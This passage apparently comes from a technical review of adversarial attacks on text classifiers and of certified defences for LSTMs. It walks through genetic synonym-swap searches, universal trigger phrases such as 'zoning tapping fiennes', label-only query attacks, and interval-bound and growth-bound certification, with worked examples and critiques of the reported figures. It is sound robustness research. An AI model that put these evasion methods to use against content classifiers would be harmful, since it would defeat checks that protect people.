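The attacker uses the vectors in step 2 only to build the synonym set, and they are not part of the classifier. Distance in embedding space therefore now measures similarity of meaning rather than the size of the perturbation to the model's input. The language model then narrows the set to words that fit the sentence.

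The search itself imitates natural selection. It starts by applying Perturb to the original review 60 times, which gives 60 versions with one changed word each. Then it repeats this loop for up to 20 generations:

1. Run the classifier on all 60 versions. The *fitness* of a version is the probability of the wrong label.
2. If the fittest version already gets the wrong label, stop.
3. Otherwise, copy the fittest version unchanged into the next generation.
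4. Create the other 59 from pairs of parents, choosing fitter versions more often. At each position, the child takes the word from one parent or the other with equal probability.
5. Apply Perturb once to each child.

Mixing two versions word by word works because the attack only replaces words, so all versions have the same length. If each parent has ten changes in different places, the child inherits ten on average and Perturb adds another. The number of changes therefore grows by roughly one per generation, though selection can speed this up or slow it down. The attack counts as a failure if it changes more than 20% of the words.

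Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM with 128 units that averages its outputs over the whole text, much like the classifier Papernot and colleagues attacked. It classified 90% of IMDB test reviews correctly. Alzantot and colleagues cut the reviews to 100 words and attacked 1,000 that the model had classified correctly. They succeeded on 97%, changing 14.7% of the words on average. If the sample is typical, the model's *accuracy under attack*, the share of test texts it still classifies correctly, was about 3%.

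Applying Perturb greedily, without a population, succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. Some of the attack's strength therefore comes from finding changes that work together. With four candidates per call to Perturb, a full run of 20 generations could need about 6,000 queries.

In one negative review, the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" three times, "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier's prediction changed from negative with 78.0% confidence to positive with 59.8% confidence. "The one part I regarded slightly funny" is clumsy English, but the new version still clearly reads as negative.

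Twenty volunteers then labelled 100 of the successful examples. According to the abstract, they gave 92.3% of the examples their original label, but according to the description of the study, 92.3% of the responses matched the original label. From the second version, we can't tell how many reviews a majority of readers would have relabelled. Alzantot and colleagues also don't report how often volunteers agreed with the labels of unaltered reviews, so some of the remaining 7.7% may be ordinary disagreement.

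The volunteers noticed the changes, rating the pairs of original and altered reviews 2.23 on average on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). That is close to the middle of the scale, though Alzantot and colleagues call it a small difference. The attack seems better at preserving the label than at going unnoticed.

### Words that work on any review

If the same few words fool the classifier on most reviews, an attacker doesn't need to search again for each one. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for such words to put in front of any text. Gao and Oates's universal vector had a similar purpose, but it required access to BERT's embeddings, whereas anyone can paste words into a review.

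The search starts with the trigger "the the the" and adds it to each review in a batch of positive reviews. It computes the average gradient of the loss for the label "negative", then uses HotFlip's formula to rank all possible replacements for each trigger word by how much they should lower this loss, making "negative" more likely. The attack then runs the classifier with the top 20 candidates, keeps the best, and repeats the process on further batches. Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates greatly improved the results, which would make sense if the first-order estimate is good enough for a shortlist but not for the final choice.

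They barred words that express sentiment, since putting "awful" in front of a positive review would prove little. They attacked a bidirectional LSTM trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of short passages from film reviews. Before the attack, the model classified 86.2% of positive reviews correctly.

| Words put in front of a positive review | Accuracy on positive reviews |
|---|---|
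| None | 86.2% |
| One | 46% |
| Three ("zoning tapping fiennes") | 29.1% |
| Ten | 13% |

A trigger for the opposite direction, "comedy comedy blutarsky", reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

These results don't depend on good synonyms, because the original review is intact and a reader can ignore the nonsense at the front. An LSTM could learn to ignore it too, by keeping the input gate nearly closed for words without sentiment, but this one hadn't. In a bidirectional LSTM, the backward half processes the words at the front last, which may give them extra influence.

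Wallace and colleagues attribute some triggers to accidental patterns in the training data. In a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction and also one of the most effective triggers. They report no such analysis for the sentiment triggers, but "Fiennes" and "blutarsky" look like names from films, so they may resemble "uwe" and "boll", which the Stanford students found among the words most typical of negative reviews.

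### Two places where a classifier can fail

Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* that classifiers have two sources of vulnerability, one in the embedding layer and one in the hidden layers after it. A flipped label doesn't show which part of the classifier is at fault.

They base this partly on a comparison of an LSTM with Naive Bayes, a much older classifier that has no hidden layers. Naive Bayes gives each word a fixed weight according to how often it occurs in each class, and adds up the weights:

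$$\log\frac{p(\text{positive} \mid \text{text})}{p(\text{negative} \mid \text{text})} = c + \sum_{w \in \text{text}} \log\frac{p(w \mid \text{positive})}{p(w \mid \text{negative})} ,$$

where $c$ depends on how common the two classes are.

Replacing "definitely" with "certainly" changes the result by the difference between their weights. If two words mean the same but one appears more often in negative reviews, swapping that one in favours "negative". These differences add up, so ten swaps that each double the odds of "negative" multiply them by 1,024, enough to overturn a positive prediction made with 99.9% confidence.

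Kuleshov and colleagues explain such differences in two ways. In a large vocabulary, many words are too rare for their frequencies to be reliable. Other pairs of words are used differently, as in "awfully great deal" and "awfully bad". They call these errors *embedding-based* because they resemble a neural network assigning different vectors to words that people treat as equivalent. *Representation-based* errors arise later, when a replacement pushes the text's internal representation into a region where the hidden layers perform poorly, as they do for adversarial images.

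In the experiment, a greedy search tried the 15 nearest words for each word, again with vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together. It could change up to half of the words, as long as the average word vector and the text's probability under a language model stayed close to their original values. The accuracies on Yelp reviews were:

| Classifier | Original | Random replacements | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
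| Naive Bayes | 87.9% | 86.8% | 9.0% |
| LSTM | 95.3% | 94.5% | 24.0% |
| Convolutional network on words | 94.9% | 94.7% | 39.0% |
| Convolutional network on characters | 95.1% | 93.1% | 53.0% |

Random replacements did little damage, much like random noise in embedding space. Linear classifiers such as Naive Bayes were more affected than neural ones, according to these figures and the paper's own discussion, although the abstract states the opposite.

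The collapse of Naive Bayes shows that a classifier can be vulnerable to synonym swaps without any hidden layers, but the LSTM may fail for a different reason. Kuleshov and colleagues say they also observed representation-based errors, but they report no experiment that separates the two sources of error within one network.

In their transfer tests, reviews altered to fool Naive Bayes left the LSTM 77% accurate, while reviews altered to fool the LSTM itself left it only 17% accurate. If both models failed mainly because of the same chance patterns in word frequency, the first set should have lowered the LSTM's accuracy more. Most of the LSTM's errors therefore seem to depend on something specific to it, possibly its hidden layers or its word embeddings.

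Embedding perturbations can help to separate faults in the embedding table, which assigns vectors to words, from faults in the later layers. They bypass the table, so when a tiny perturbation flips a label, the fault lies in how the later layers respond. The effect of a synonym swap also depends on how far apart the table puts the two words. A model can therefore resist synonym swaps and still be vulnerable to embedding perturbations. For example, if "definitely" and "certainly" had the same vector, swapping them could never change the LSTM's output, but a small shift of their shared vector still might.

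### Altered vectors and altered texts

| | Embedding perturbation | Synonym swaps | Universal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Gradients, and a way to insert vectors after the embedding layer | Output probabilities, or gradients for HotFlip | Gradients to find the trigger, then only the ability to submit text |
| Budget | Length of the shift, such as 5 for a whole review | Share of words changed, such as 20% | Number of words added, such as one to ten |
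| Can a person read the result? | No | Yes, though it may be awkward | Yes, with odd words at the front |
| How researchers check the label | They assume that a small shift preserves it | Word similarity, language models and human readers | They leave the original text intact and bar sentiment words |
| What a success proves | The later layers react sharply to vectors near this review | The model misclassifies a real text, if readers keep the original label | Irrelevant words can override the rest of many reviews |

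A text attack demonstrates an error on real text only if its check on the label is sound.

### When the meaning changes

Lei and colleagues complain that earlier attacks either changed too many words or changed the meaning, and examples from Kuleshov and colleagues give this complaint some support. In one restaurant review, "the second worst thai food" became "the second largest thai food", and meat that had been "chewy" became "succulent". These swaps remove the criticism that made the review negative. In another, an "amazing burger" became a "surprising cheeseburger", and the manager went from "super sweet" to "super sugary". Kuleshov and colleagues list ungrammatical, meaning-changing and factually false replacements among their attack's errors.

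The best evidence that these attacks mostly preserve a text's true label comes from human readers. Kuleshov and colleagues asked five people to label each of 100 Yelp reviews before and after the attack on the LSTM. Human accuracy fell from 93% to 87%, while the LSTM's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 95.3% to 24.0%. Even if the six-point human drop came entirely from reviews whose true label the attack had reversed, it would explain only a small part of the model's 71-point drop. Similarly, multiplying Alzantot and colleagues' 97% success rate by the 92.3% of human responses that matched the original label lowers it to about 90%.

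This reply is limited because readers who must choose between "positive" and "negative" may keep the original label even when a swap has made a review much milder. A classifier can reasonably become less confident about such a review. Success rates also depend heavily on how much change researchers permit, so they are hard to interpret without knowing the rules. HotFlip succeeded on 2% of snippets with strict rules and at most two swaps, while the genetic algorithm succeeded on 97% of reviews with looser rules and up to 20 swaps per 100 words. The models and texts also differed, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

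Bad grammar is a less serious objection. If readers still understand an awkward review as negative, the classifier is wrong to label it positive. Awkwardness matters more if the attacker has to get the text past a suspicious person. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that errors are common anyway in areas such as spam. Their readers rated the writing quality of the Yelp reviews 2.37 out of 5 before the attack and 2.38 after it.

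### Attacking with a hundred queries

More recent attacks often assume much less access. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to the predicted label, without probabilities, and to 100 queries per text.

Their attack first looks for a small *pivot set*, a group of words that keeps the prediction stable as long as they remain in the text. It tests a group by randomly masking other words and counting how often the label stays the same. It uses a statistical procedure to select the next group to test, so that few queries go to unpromising ones. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the attack starts with "great" and then adds "character". It then replaces the pivot words with near neighbours from the same kind of adjusted vectors that Alzantot and colleagues used, choosing the version most similar to the original sentence.

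Against an LSTM, this attack succeeded on 16.8% of Yelp reviews, changing 1.4% of the words, and on 50.6% of short film-review snippets, changing 5.1%. The best of seven rival attacks reached 14.5% and 48.3% with the same number of queries. The attack succeeded less often against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, at 3.9% and 32.1%. These rates are far below the genetic algorithm's 97%, but that algorithm could use dozens of times as many queries and change many more words.

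Liang and colleagues also ran a study with ten people to find out which attack chose more predictable and reasonable words, but they did not test whether the altered texts kept their labels. Testing this is especially important for an attack that targets the words a prediction depends on. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", the pivot words are "hard" and "resist", and Liang and colleagues write that "modification destroys the positive sentiment". If it also does so for a human reader, the classifier is right to change its answer.

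## Proving that no allowed word change flips an LSTM (2019 to 2026)

There are too many allowed texts to prove a classifier robust to synonym swaps by testing each one. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted the texts an attacker could make from an IMDB review by replacing words with others from their synonym sets. The median review had $10^{31}$ versions, and the review with the most had $10^{271}$.

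They returned to embedding space to avoid testing each combination of synonyms separately. They enclosed a word's synonyms, which are separate points in that space, in a continuous region and calculated how far the classifier's output could move over the whole region. If the output stays on the correct side of the threshold everywhere, no combination of synonyms can flip the label. This gives *certified robustness*, a proof that no change in a stated set alters the model's prediction.

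The reasoning works in only one direction. Let $m(s)$ be the correct label's lead over the other label, $T$ the set of allowed texts, $R$ a region of embedding space that contains them all, and $B$ a calculated lower bound on $m$ over $R$. Then

$$B \;\le\; \min_{s \in R} m(s) \;\le\; \min_{s \in T} m(s) .$$

If $B$ is positive, every allowed text keeps its label. If $B$ is negative, the classifier may still be robust, because the label might flip only at points of $R$ that match no text, or nowhere in $R$, since $B$ can lie well below the true minimum. An embedding perturbation inside $R$ that flips the label therefore rules out a proof based on $R$, but there may be no allowed text that flips it.

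Giving all synonyms the same vector would be an easier way to ensure that swapping them never changes the output, but Jia and colleagues found that it would merge far too many words, because near-synonyms form long chains. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### From a synonym set to a box

Their region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. If $S_t$ is the synonym set of the word in position $t$, including the word itself, the box runs in each coordinate $j$ from

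$$\ell_{t,j} = \min_{k \in S_t} v_{k,j} \qquad \text{to} \qquad u_{t,j} = \max_{k \in S_t} v_{k,j} .$$

The whole review gets one box per word. The number of combinations no longer matters, since the calculation handles all of them at once.

A box can be much larger than the set of words inside it. In the three-word example, suppose an attacker may replace the first word of "The plot works" with "plot". (The two aren't synonyms, but this small vocabulary has none.) Their vectors are (−0.4, 0.9) and (0.4, −0.8), so the box runs from −0.4 to 0.4 in one coordinate and from −0.8 to 0.9 in the other. The classifier computes $w \cdot x$ with $w = (1, 0.5)$, which is 0.05 for "the" and 0 for "plot". At the corner (−0.4, −0.8), which isn't the vector of any word, it is −0.8.

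The two allowed texts score 0.4405 and 0.4, so both are safely positive. The bound from the box is

$$0.81 \times (-0.8) + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.4 = -0.248 ,$$

and the proof fails. Calculating $w \cdot x$ for each word first and drawing the box afterwards would give the interval [0, 0.05] and a lower bound of 0.4, which is exact.

Jia and colleagues use the same idea. They pass each pretrained GloVe vector through a small trainable layer before drawing the box, so that training can rearrange the vectors until boxes fit them closely. A convolutional network reached 72.5% certified accuracy on their development reviews with this method, but at most 52.2% when they removed the layer or drew the box before it.

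### Passing intervals through an LSTM

*Interval bound propagation*, which researchers had already used on image classifiers, replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. Applying it to an LSTM requires rules for computing these limits for three kinds of operation.

The input to a gate is a weighted sum. The sum is largest when the inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and those with negative weights are at their lower limits, and smallest in the opposite case. With weights of 1 and −0.5 and inputs in [0, 0.4] and [−0.4, 0.4], the sum lies in [−0.2, 0.6].

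The functions $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ always increase, so applying them to the two ends of an input range gives the two ends of the output range. If the sum above is the input to a forget gate, the gate's value lies between $\sigma(-0.2) = 0.450$ and $\sigma(0.6) = 0.646$.

The gate then multiplies the old cell state, and both factors are now intervals. The extreme values of a product occur at the ends, so there are four products to check. For a cell state in [−0.5, 1.0], they are

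| | Cell state −0.5 | Cell state 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate 0.450 | −0.225 | 0.450 |
| Gate 0.646 | −0.323 | 0.646 |

The remembered part of the cell state therefore lies in [−0.323, 0.646]. Suppose the input gate lies in [0.4, 0.6] and the candidate memory in [−0.2, 0.3]. Their product lies in [−0.12, 0.18], and adding the two intervals gives a new cell state in [−0.443, 0.826]. Applying the same rules to the output gate and the final layer gives an interval for the classifier's score.

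Each rule is exact if its inputs can vary independently. In an LSTM they can't, because the gates and the cell state all depend on the same earlier words. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the forget gate lies somewhere in [0.90, 0.98], the input gate always equals one minus the forget gate, and both the old cell state and the candidate memory are 0.5. The new cell state is then a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.5, so it stays at 0.5 however many words follow. Interval arithmetic ignores the link between the gates and combines the highest forget gate with the highest input gate:

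| Words read | True cell state | Calculated interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | [0.46, 0.54] |
| 10 | 0.5 | [0.24, 0.87] |
| 100 | 0.5 | [0.10, 2.23] |

The interval grows because each step multiplies the previous error by the forget gate, which is close to 1, and adds new error. With a forget gate in [0.450, 0.646], old errors would fade faster and the interval would never exceed [0.32, 0.78]. A forget gate close to 1 lets an LSTM remember early words, but it also preserves the slack in the bounds. In a real LSTM, a wider interval for the cell state also widens the interval for the hidden state, which widens the intervals for the next word's gates.

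### Training for a bound that holds

Calculating these bounds for an ordinary LSTM proves almost nothing. Jia and colleagues couldn't certify a single one of the 1,000 IMDB test reviews they tried. They therefore trained the network to have good bounds. If $J$ is the ordinary loss and $\bar J$ the calculated upper limit on the loss over all the boxes, the new loss is

$$(1-\kappa)\,J + \kappa\,\bar J ,$$

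where $\kappa$ rose to 0.8 during training on IMDB. The upper limit comes from ordinary arithmetic on the network's parameters, so backpropagation can reduce it like any other loss.

At the start of training, each box contained only the original word's vector, and it gradually grew to full size. With full-sized boxes from the beginning, the LSTM's certified accuracy on development reviews was 43.7% instead of 62.5%.

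The synonym sets covered only 50,000 words, and the attacker could not replace any others. A network could have received certificates by basing its predictions on the other words, so Jia and colleagues deleted those words from the reviews.

Their LSTM read each review in both directions and averaged its hidden states. They measured its accuracy against the genetic attack, which they ran for 40 generations. They also measured the share of reviews for which they could prove that the LSTM gave the correct label after any allowed combination of word changes.

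| Training | LSTM: under attack | LSTM: certified | Convolutional: under attack | Convolutional: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random synonym swaps | 33.0% | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Each model's true robustness lies between its certified accuracy, which may be too low, and its accuracy under attack, which may be too high because the attack can miss an altered text that fools the model. For the LSTM trained with interval bounds, only 17 of the 1,000 reviews are in doubt. For the LSTM trained on random swaps, true robustness could be anywhere from 0% to 33%.

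The LSTM had lower certified accuracy than a model that averages word vectors and ignores their order, which reached 68.9%. Jia and colleagues suggest that bounds may loosen along the LSTM's long chain of calculations. But the LSTM's accuracy under attack was also lower, at 64.7% against 70.5%, so loose bounds can't be the whole explanation. Training to reduce a loose bound may have made the LSTM a worse classifier.

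Certified training also lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews. Jia and colleagues report that their convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, and that it classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, found that a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 77.6%, which amounts to 2,875 more errors on the 25,000 IMDB test reviews.

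The benefit of the proof is clearest in the errors that remain. When the genetic attack fooled the ordinary convolutional network, the network had been more than 70% confident in its original answer in 92% of cases, compared with only 14% for the certified version. The attack either fooled the certified version by changing a couple of words or failed, so combining many small changes almost never worked.

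Jia and colleagues also tested whether a certified LSTM can still remember earlier words. Given sequences of three to ten words, it had to decide whether the first word matched the last while an attacker could replace every word in between with any other. It reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. An LSTM can evidently learn to protect its memory from irrelevant words in a way that interval bounds can verify, although these sequences were much shorter than a film review.

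*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) also applied interval bound propagation to text in the same month. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the intervals grow exponentially with network depth and become too loose to use on BERT. That paper's method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

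### A ball around each word

A certificate can also cover embedding perturbations without using synonym sets. In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) let every input vector of a recurrent network move anywhere within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around its original position. They look for the largest $\epsilon$ at which they can still prove that the label stays the same. This value is a lower limit on the smallest perturbation that flips the label, while a successful attack gives an upper limit.

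Some methods bound each gate with straight lines instead of intervals. For a gate input $v$ between −0.2 and 0.6, interval arithmetic gives only the range [0.450, 0.646] for $\sigma(v)$, which is 0.195 wide. Over the same inputs, $\sigma(v)$ also lies between two parallel lines with a slope of 0.244 that are only 0.002 apart. The lines preserve how the gate depends on its input, so if the same word raises one part of the calculation and lowers another, the two effects can cancel.

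An LSTM also multiplies gates by states, and a product of two varying quantities needs planes instead of lines:

$$\alpha_L v + \beta_L z + \gamma_L \;\le\; \sigma(v)\,z \;\le\; \alpha_U v + \beta_U z + \gamma_U .$$

Ko and colleagues find suitable planes by gradient descent. They start at the output and substitute these bounds backwards, one step at a time, until the score has a lower limit that is linear in the word vectors. The worst point in each ball then follows from a formula. For balls measured by ordinary length, the limit has the form

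$$\text{score} \;\ge\; C - \epsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\lambda_t\|_2 ,$$

where $\lambda_t$ contains the weights on word $t$ and $C$ is the value of the linear limit at the original vectors. The lines and planes themselves depend on $\epsilon$, since larger balls allow a wider range of gate inputs. Ko and colleagues therefore try a value, raise it if the proof succeeds, lower it if the proof fails, and repeat.

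The classifier in the three-word example is already linear, so its limit is exact. The lowest possible score for "The plot works" is

$$0.4405 - \epsilon \times 1.118 \times (0.81 + 0.9 + 1) = 0.4405 - 3.03\,\epsilon ,$$

which stays positive up to $\epsilon \approx 0.145$. No shift of up to 0.145 per word can flip the label. But the closest pair of words in the vocabulary is 0.510 apart, so each ball contains only its own word. The certificate rules out small embedding perturbations and covers no word substitution at all.

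Real embeddings have the same problem. With Miyato and colleagues' normalised vectors, a ball around "great" would need a radius of about 11 to reach the nearest other word. A proof over balls that large would also have to cover a vast number of points between word vectors.

The method is also slow. On a server with 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours to certify 1,000 inputs for LSTMs that read four steps, and a day for LSTMs that read 14. The inputs came from images of handwritten digits. The certified radius generally shrank as the number of steps rose. Looser bounds may explain part of this, but an attacker who can alter every step also has more steps to alter in a longer input.

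Ko and colleagues can also fix every step except one and find the certified radius for that step alone. On text, this would give a separate radius for each word. A small radius may mean that the prediction is fragile at that step, or only that the bound is loose there.

### Bounding the slope

Bouri and Saoud limit how steeply an LSTM's output can change. Let $F$ be the function that an LSTM cell computes, which takes the current word vector, the previous hidden state and the previous cell state and returns the new hidden state. A *growth bound matrix* $M$ has one entry for each output $i$ and input $j$, and each entry is at least as large as the corresponding derivative anywhere in the allowed range:

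$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le M_{ij} \quad \text{for all } x .$$

If the inputs change by $\delta$, the mean value theorem then limits the change in each output:

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| .$$

The entries come from interval arithmetic on the derivatives. For example, when a gate input is between −0.2 and 0.6, the slope of $\sigma$ is between 0.229 and 0.25. The LSTM takes 300-dimensional word vectors and has 64 hidden units, so each direction has a matrix with 64 rows and 428 columns.

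The matrix enters training as a penalty. With $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ as the ordinary classification loss, the new loss is

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{ce} + \beta \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} .$$

On IMDB, the penalty reduced the sum of the entries from 96.50 to 45.33. Training took 25 seconds per epoch, compared with 4 minutes 53 seconds for interval bound propagation on the same kind of LSTM.

It is faster partly because Bouri and Saoud calculate the matrix only for the last cell in each direction, and this weakens what they can prove. In the three-word example, the last cell computes $0.9\,h_2 + w \cdot x_3$, so its matrix is the single row (1, 0.5, 0.9). Replacing "the" with "fails" does not change the last word but lowers $h_2$ by 0.405, and the matrix correctly limits the change in the score to $0.9 \times 0.405 = 0.3645$. But using that limit requires knowing how far $h_2$ can move, which depends on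 the earlier cells. A certificate for the whole review would have to track the change through every cell.

The penalty may still help throughout the network, since every cell in a given direction uses the same weights. Bouri and Saoud tested this with attacks. They describe the result as "84.3% certified robust accuracy", but the figure in their table is accuracy under one particular attack, not the share of reviews proved robust.

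### Bounding the curvature

A year later, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added a limit on how quickly the slope itself changes. Their *smooth growth bound tensor* $\mathcal{T}$ bounds every second derivative:

$$\left|\frac{\partial^2 F_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}(x)\right| \le \mathcal{T}_{ijk} \quad \text{for all } x .$$

For an LSTM of the same size, that makes 64 × 428 × 428, or about 11.7 million entries per direction. Training minimises

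$$\mathcal{L}_{ce} + \beta \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} + \gamma \sum_{i,j,k} \mathcal{T}_{ijk} ,$$

again for the last cells only. The argument for the extra term is that word substitutions move vectors a long way, so a small slope at the original text isn't enough. A search that changes several words at once can also exploit the way they interact, which depends on second derivatives.

Their theorem limits the change in the output by

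$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} \mathcal{T}_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k| .$$

They claim that the method gives tighter certificates, but this formula can't do so for a given network. The matrix $M$ already bounds the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself. The second sum is never negative, so adding it can only loosen the bound.

Using the actual gradient at the original text in place of $M$ would give a tighter limit. For example, moving the input of $\tanh$ from 2 to 1.8 changes the output by 0.017. The greatest slope of $\tanh$ is 1, which gives a first-order limit of 0.2, or 0.215 with the curvature term. Using the actual slope at 2, which is 0.071, with the same curvature term lowers the limit to 0.030.

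Both papers test bidirectional LSTMs on IMDB with the genetic attack, PWWS and PSO. PWWS replaces words with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, and PSO searches for good combinations of replacements from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into smaller units. The table also includes ASCC, an uncertified defence from 2021 that trains on perturbations between a word and its synonyms.

| Training | No attack | PWWS | Genetic | PSO |
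|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| ASCC | 84.3% | 74.2% | 76.8% | 75.5% |
| Growth bound matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| Matrix and smooth tensor | 88.4% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 92.4% |

The growth bound matrix did better than the earlier defences against all three attacks without lowering accuracy on unaltered reviews. Unlike interval bounds, it provides no proof that the classification of any whole review will survive all allowed word changes, and a stronger attack might lower its accuracy further.

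The last row is harder to interpret because its two accuracy figures cover different sets of reviews. Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the model had already classified correctly, so its accuracy could be higher under the PSO attack than without an attack. The other rows repeat the figures from the 2025 paper, which seems to have attacked randomly chosen test reviews, including ones the model already got wrong.

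Multiplying each figure in the last row by the model's 88.4% accuracy makes it comparable with the others and gives about 76.1%, 75.7% and 81.7%, slightly below the results for the matrix alone. On Yahoo! Answers, where the model sorts questions into ten topics, the same adjustment turns the smooth tensor's apparent lead of about 21 points into a deficit of about 9. If the 2025 figures do count all reviews, these results don't show that bounding the curvature helps.

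The 2026 paper contains another discrepancy. Its study of different penalty weights gives a best result of 82.0% for the LSTM under PWWS on IMDB, but its main table gives 86.1%.

### Words outside the synonym sets

Even a sound certificate covers only the replacements on the allowed list. In Jia and colleagues' vocabulary, 24,389 of the 50,000 words have no allowed replacement, so the box for each of these words is a single point. The proof doesn't cover substitutions for these words or even tiny perturbations of their embeddings. A certified LSTM may therefore still be vulnerable to the gradient step that Miyato and colleagues used.

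The lists also contain replacements that change the meaning. In the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print, "worst" becomes "toughest", "bad" becomes "wicked" and a "beautiful movie" becomes a "handsome movie". A certificate requires the model to give the same answer despite all of these changes. Certified training therefore teaches the model to ignore a real difference when a replacement weakens the criticism in a review. This may be one reason the model loses accuracy on ordinary text.

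Bouri and Saoud object that certified defences usually assume the attacker uses the defender's synonym sets, when a real attacker can pick any word. Their results suggest that some protection extends beyond those sets. The LSTM trained with interval bounds was 67.5% accurate against PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, and 67.8% accurate against the genetic attack, whose synonym sets resemble those Jia and colleagues used in training. But these attack results do not prove that the LSTM withstands every replacement outside the certified sets.

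A proof that covers word substitutions does not necessarily cover other kinds of edit. In 2021, Yuhao Zhang, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni extended box certificates for LSTMs to a range of programmable edits, but according to Bouri and Saoud, the method's performance drops sharply beyond two word substitutions. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions for future work, so their certificate would not cover an attack that puts "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of a review, even if it covered every allowed substitution in the review itself.

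## What embedding-space training protects, in LSTMs and transformers (2020 to 2026)

Most training against embedding perturbations, including Miyato and colleagues' method, gives no proof of robustness. The programmer has to attack the trained model to find out whether it became more robust. An attacker who types a review has to change words, which usually moves the vectors much further than the perturbations in training do, so it isn't obvious that this training protects against word changes.

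### Balls, hulls and altered texts

The answer depends on where the training looks for damaging inputs. *Norm-ball training* considers every perturbation up to a given length and minimises the worst loss it can find:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} J(\theta, s + r, y) .$$

Miyato and colleagues used one gradient step to approximate the worst-case perturbation. FreeLB, which Chen Zhu and colleagues published in 2020 for transformers, takes several steps.

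Xinshuai Dong and colleagues' ASCC (2021) searches the *convex hull* of each word's synonyms instead. The hull contains every weighted average of their vectors:

$$\tilde v_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} \alpha_{t,k}\, v_k, \qquad \alpha_{t,k} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k \in S_t} \alpha_{t,k} = 1 ,$$

where $S_t$ is the synonym set, including the word itself. Maor Ivgi and Jonathan Berant (2021) stay with real text and generate new altered versions throughout training, because a model's weak points change as it learns.

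The three-word example shows how much the choice of region matters. Suppose an attacker may replace the first word of "The plot works" with "plot", and the other two words stay fixed. The classifier's lowest score in each region is:

| Where the first vector may go | Lowest score | Contains "plot"? |
|---|---|---|
| The two words only | 0.400 | Yes |
| Convex hull of the two words | 0.400 | Yes |
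| Box around the two words | −0.248 | Yes |
| Ball of radius 0.3 around "the" | 0.169 | No |
| Ball of radius 1.88 around "the" | −1.261 | Just |

The classifier keeps its label everywhere in the small ball, but "plot" lies outside that ball, so this doesn't show whether the label survives the swap. The ball that reaches "plot" also contains many points that match no word, and at some of them the score is far below zero. Training on this ball would penalise the classifier for failures that no permitted swap could cause. The lowest score in the hull is the lower of the two words' scores, because a linear function takes its lowest value at a corner.

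An LSTM isn't linear, so its loss may be highest inside the convex hull of the synonyms' embeddings, at a mixture that doesn't match any real word. ASCC reduces this problem with a penalty that pushes the mixture's weights towards a single word.

The mismatch between balls and synonyms grows with the number of dimensions. If a synonym lies at distance $d$ in a random direction, moving to it changes the linearised loss by about $d\|g\|/\sqrt{n}$, where $g$ is the gradient for that word and $n$ the number of coordinates. Moving to the worst point of a ball with radius $d$ changes it by $d\|g\|$. With 300-dimensional vectors, requiring stability across the ball is therefore about 17 times as strict as requiring it for the synonym. Real synonyms don't lie in random directions, so the true factor may be smaller.

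A large ball can also include words with the opposite meaning. In the LSTM that Miyato and colleagues trained without perturbations, "bad" was closer to "good" than "excellent" was, by cosine distance. If the vectors have similar lengths, a ball around "good" that reaches "excellent" also contains "bad". Training on that ball with the original label would push the model to classify "good" and "bad" the same way. A hull avoids this as long as the synonym set contains no opposites.

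### Accuracy under word substitution

For LSTMs, the most direct comparison between training on slightly perturbed vectors and training on altered texts comes from Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests with HotFlip, which edited characters. Training on perturbed vectors gave some protection against real edits, but much less than training on the edits themselves.

Hull training has a much larger effect on word swaps. In Bouri and Saoud's tests, the LSTM trained with ASCC stayed 74.2% accurate under PWWS, which fooled the ordinary LSTM almost every time. Jia and colleagues' LSTM reached only 33.0% under the genetic attack after training on random synonym swaps. The two methods can't be ranked from these figures because the networks and attacks differ. But random swaps will rarely produce the most damaging of a review's many permitted versions, whereas ASCC uses gradients to search for them.

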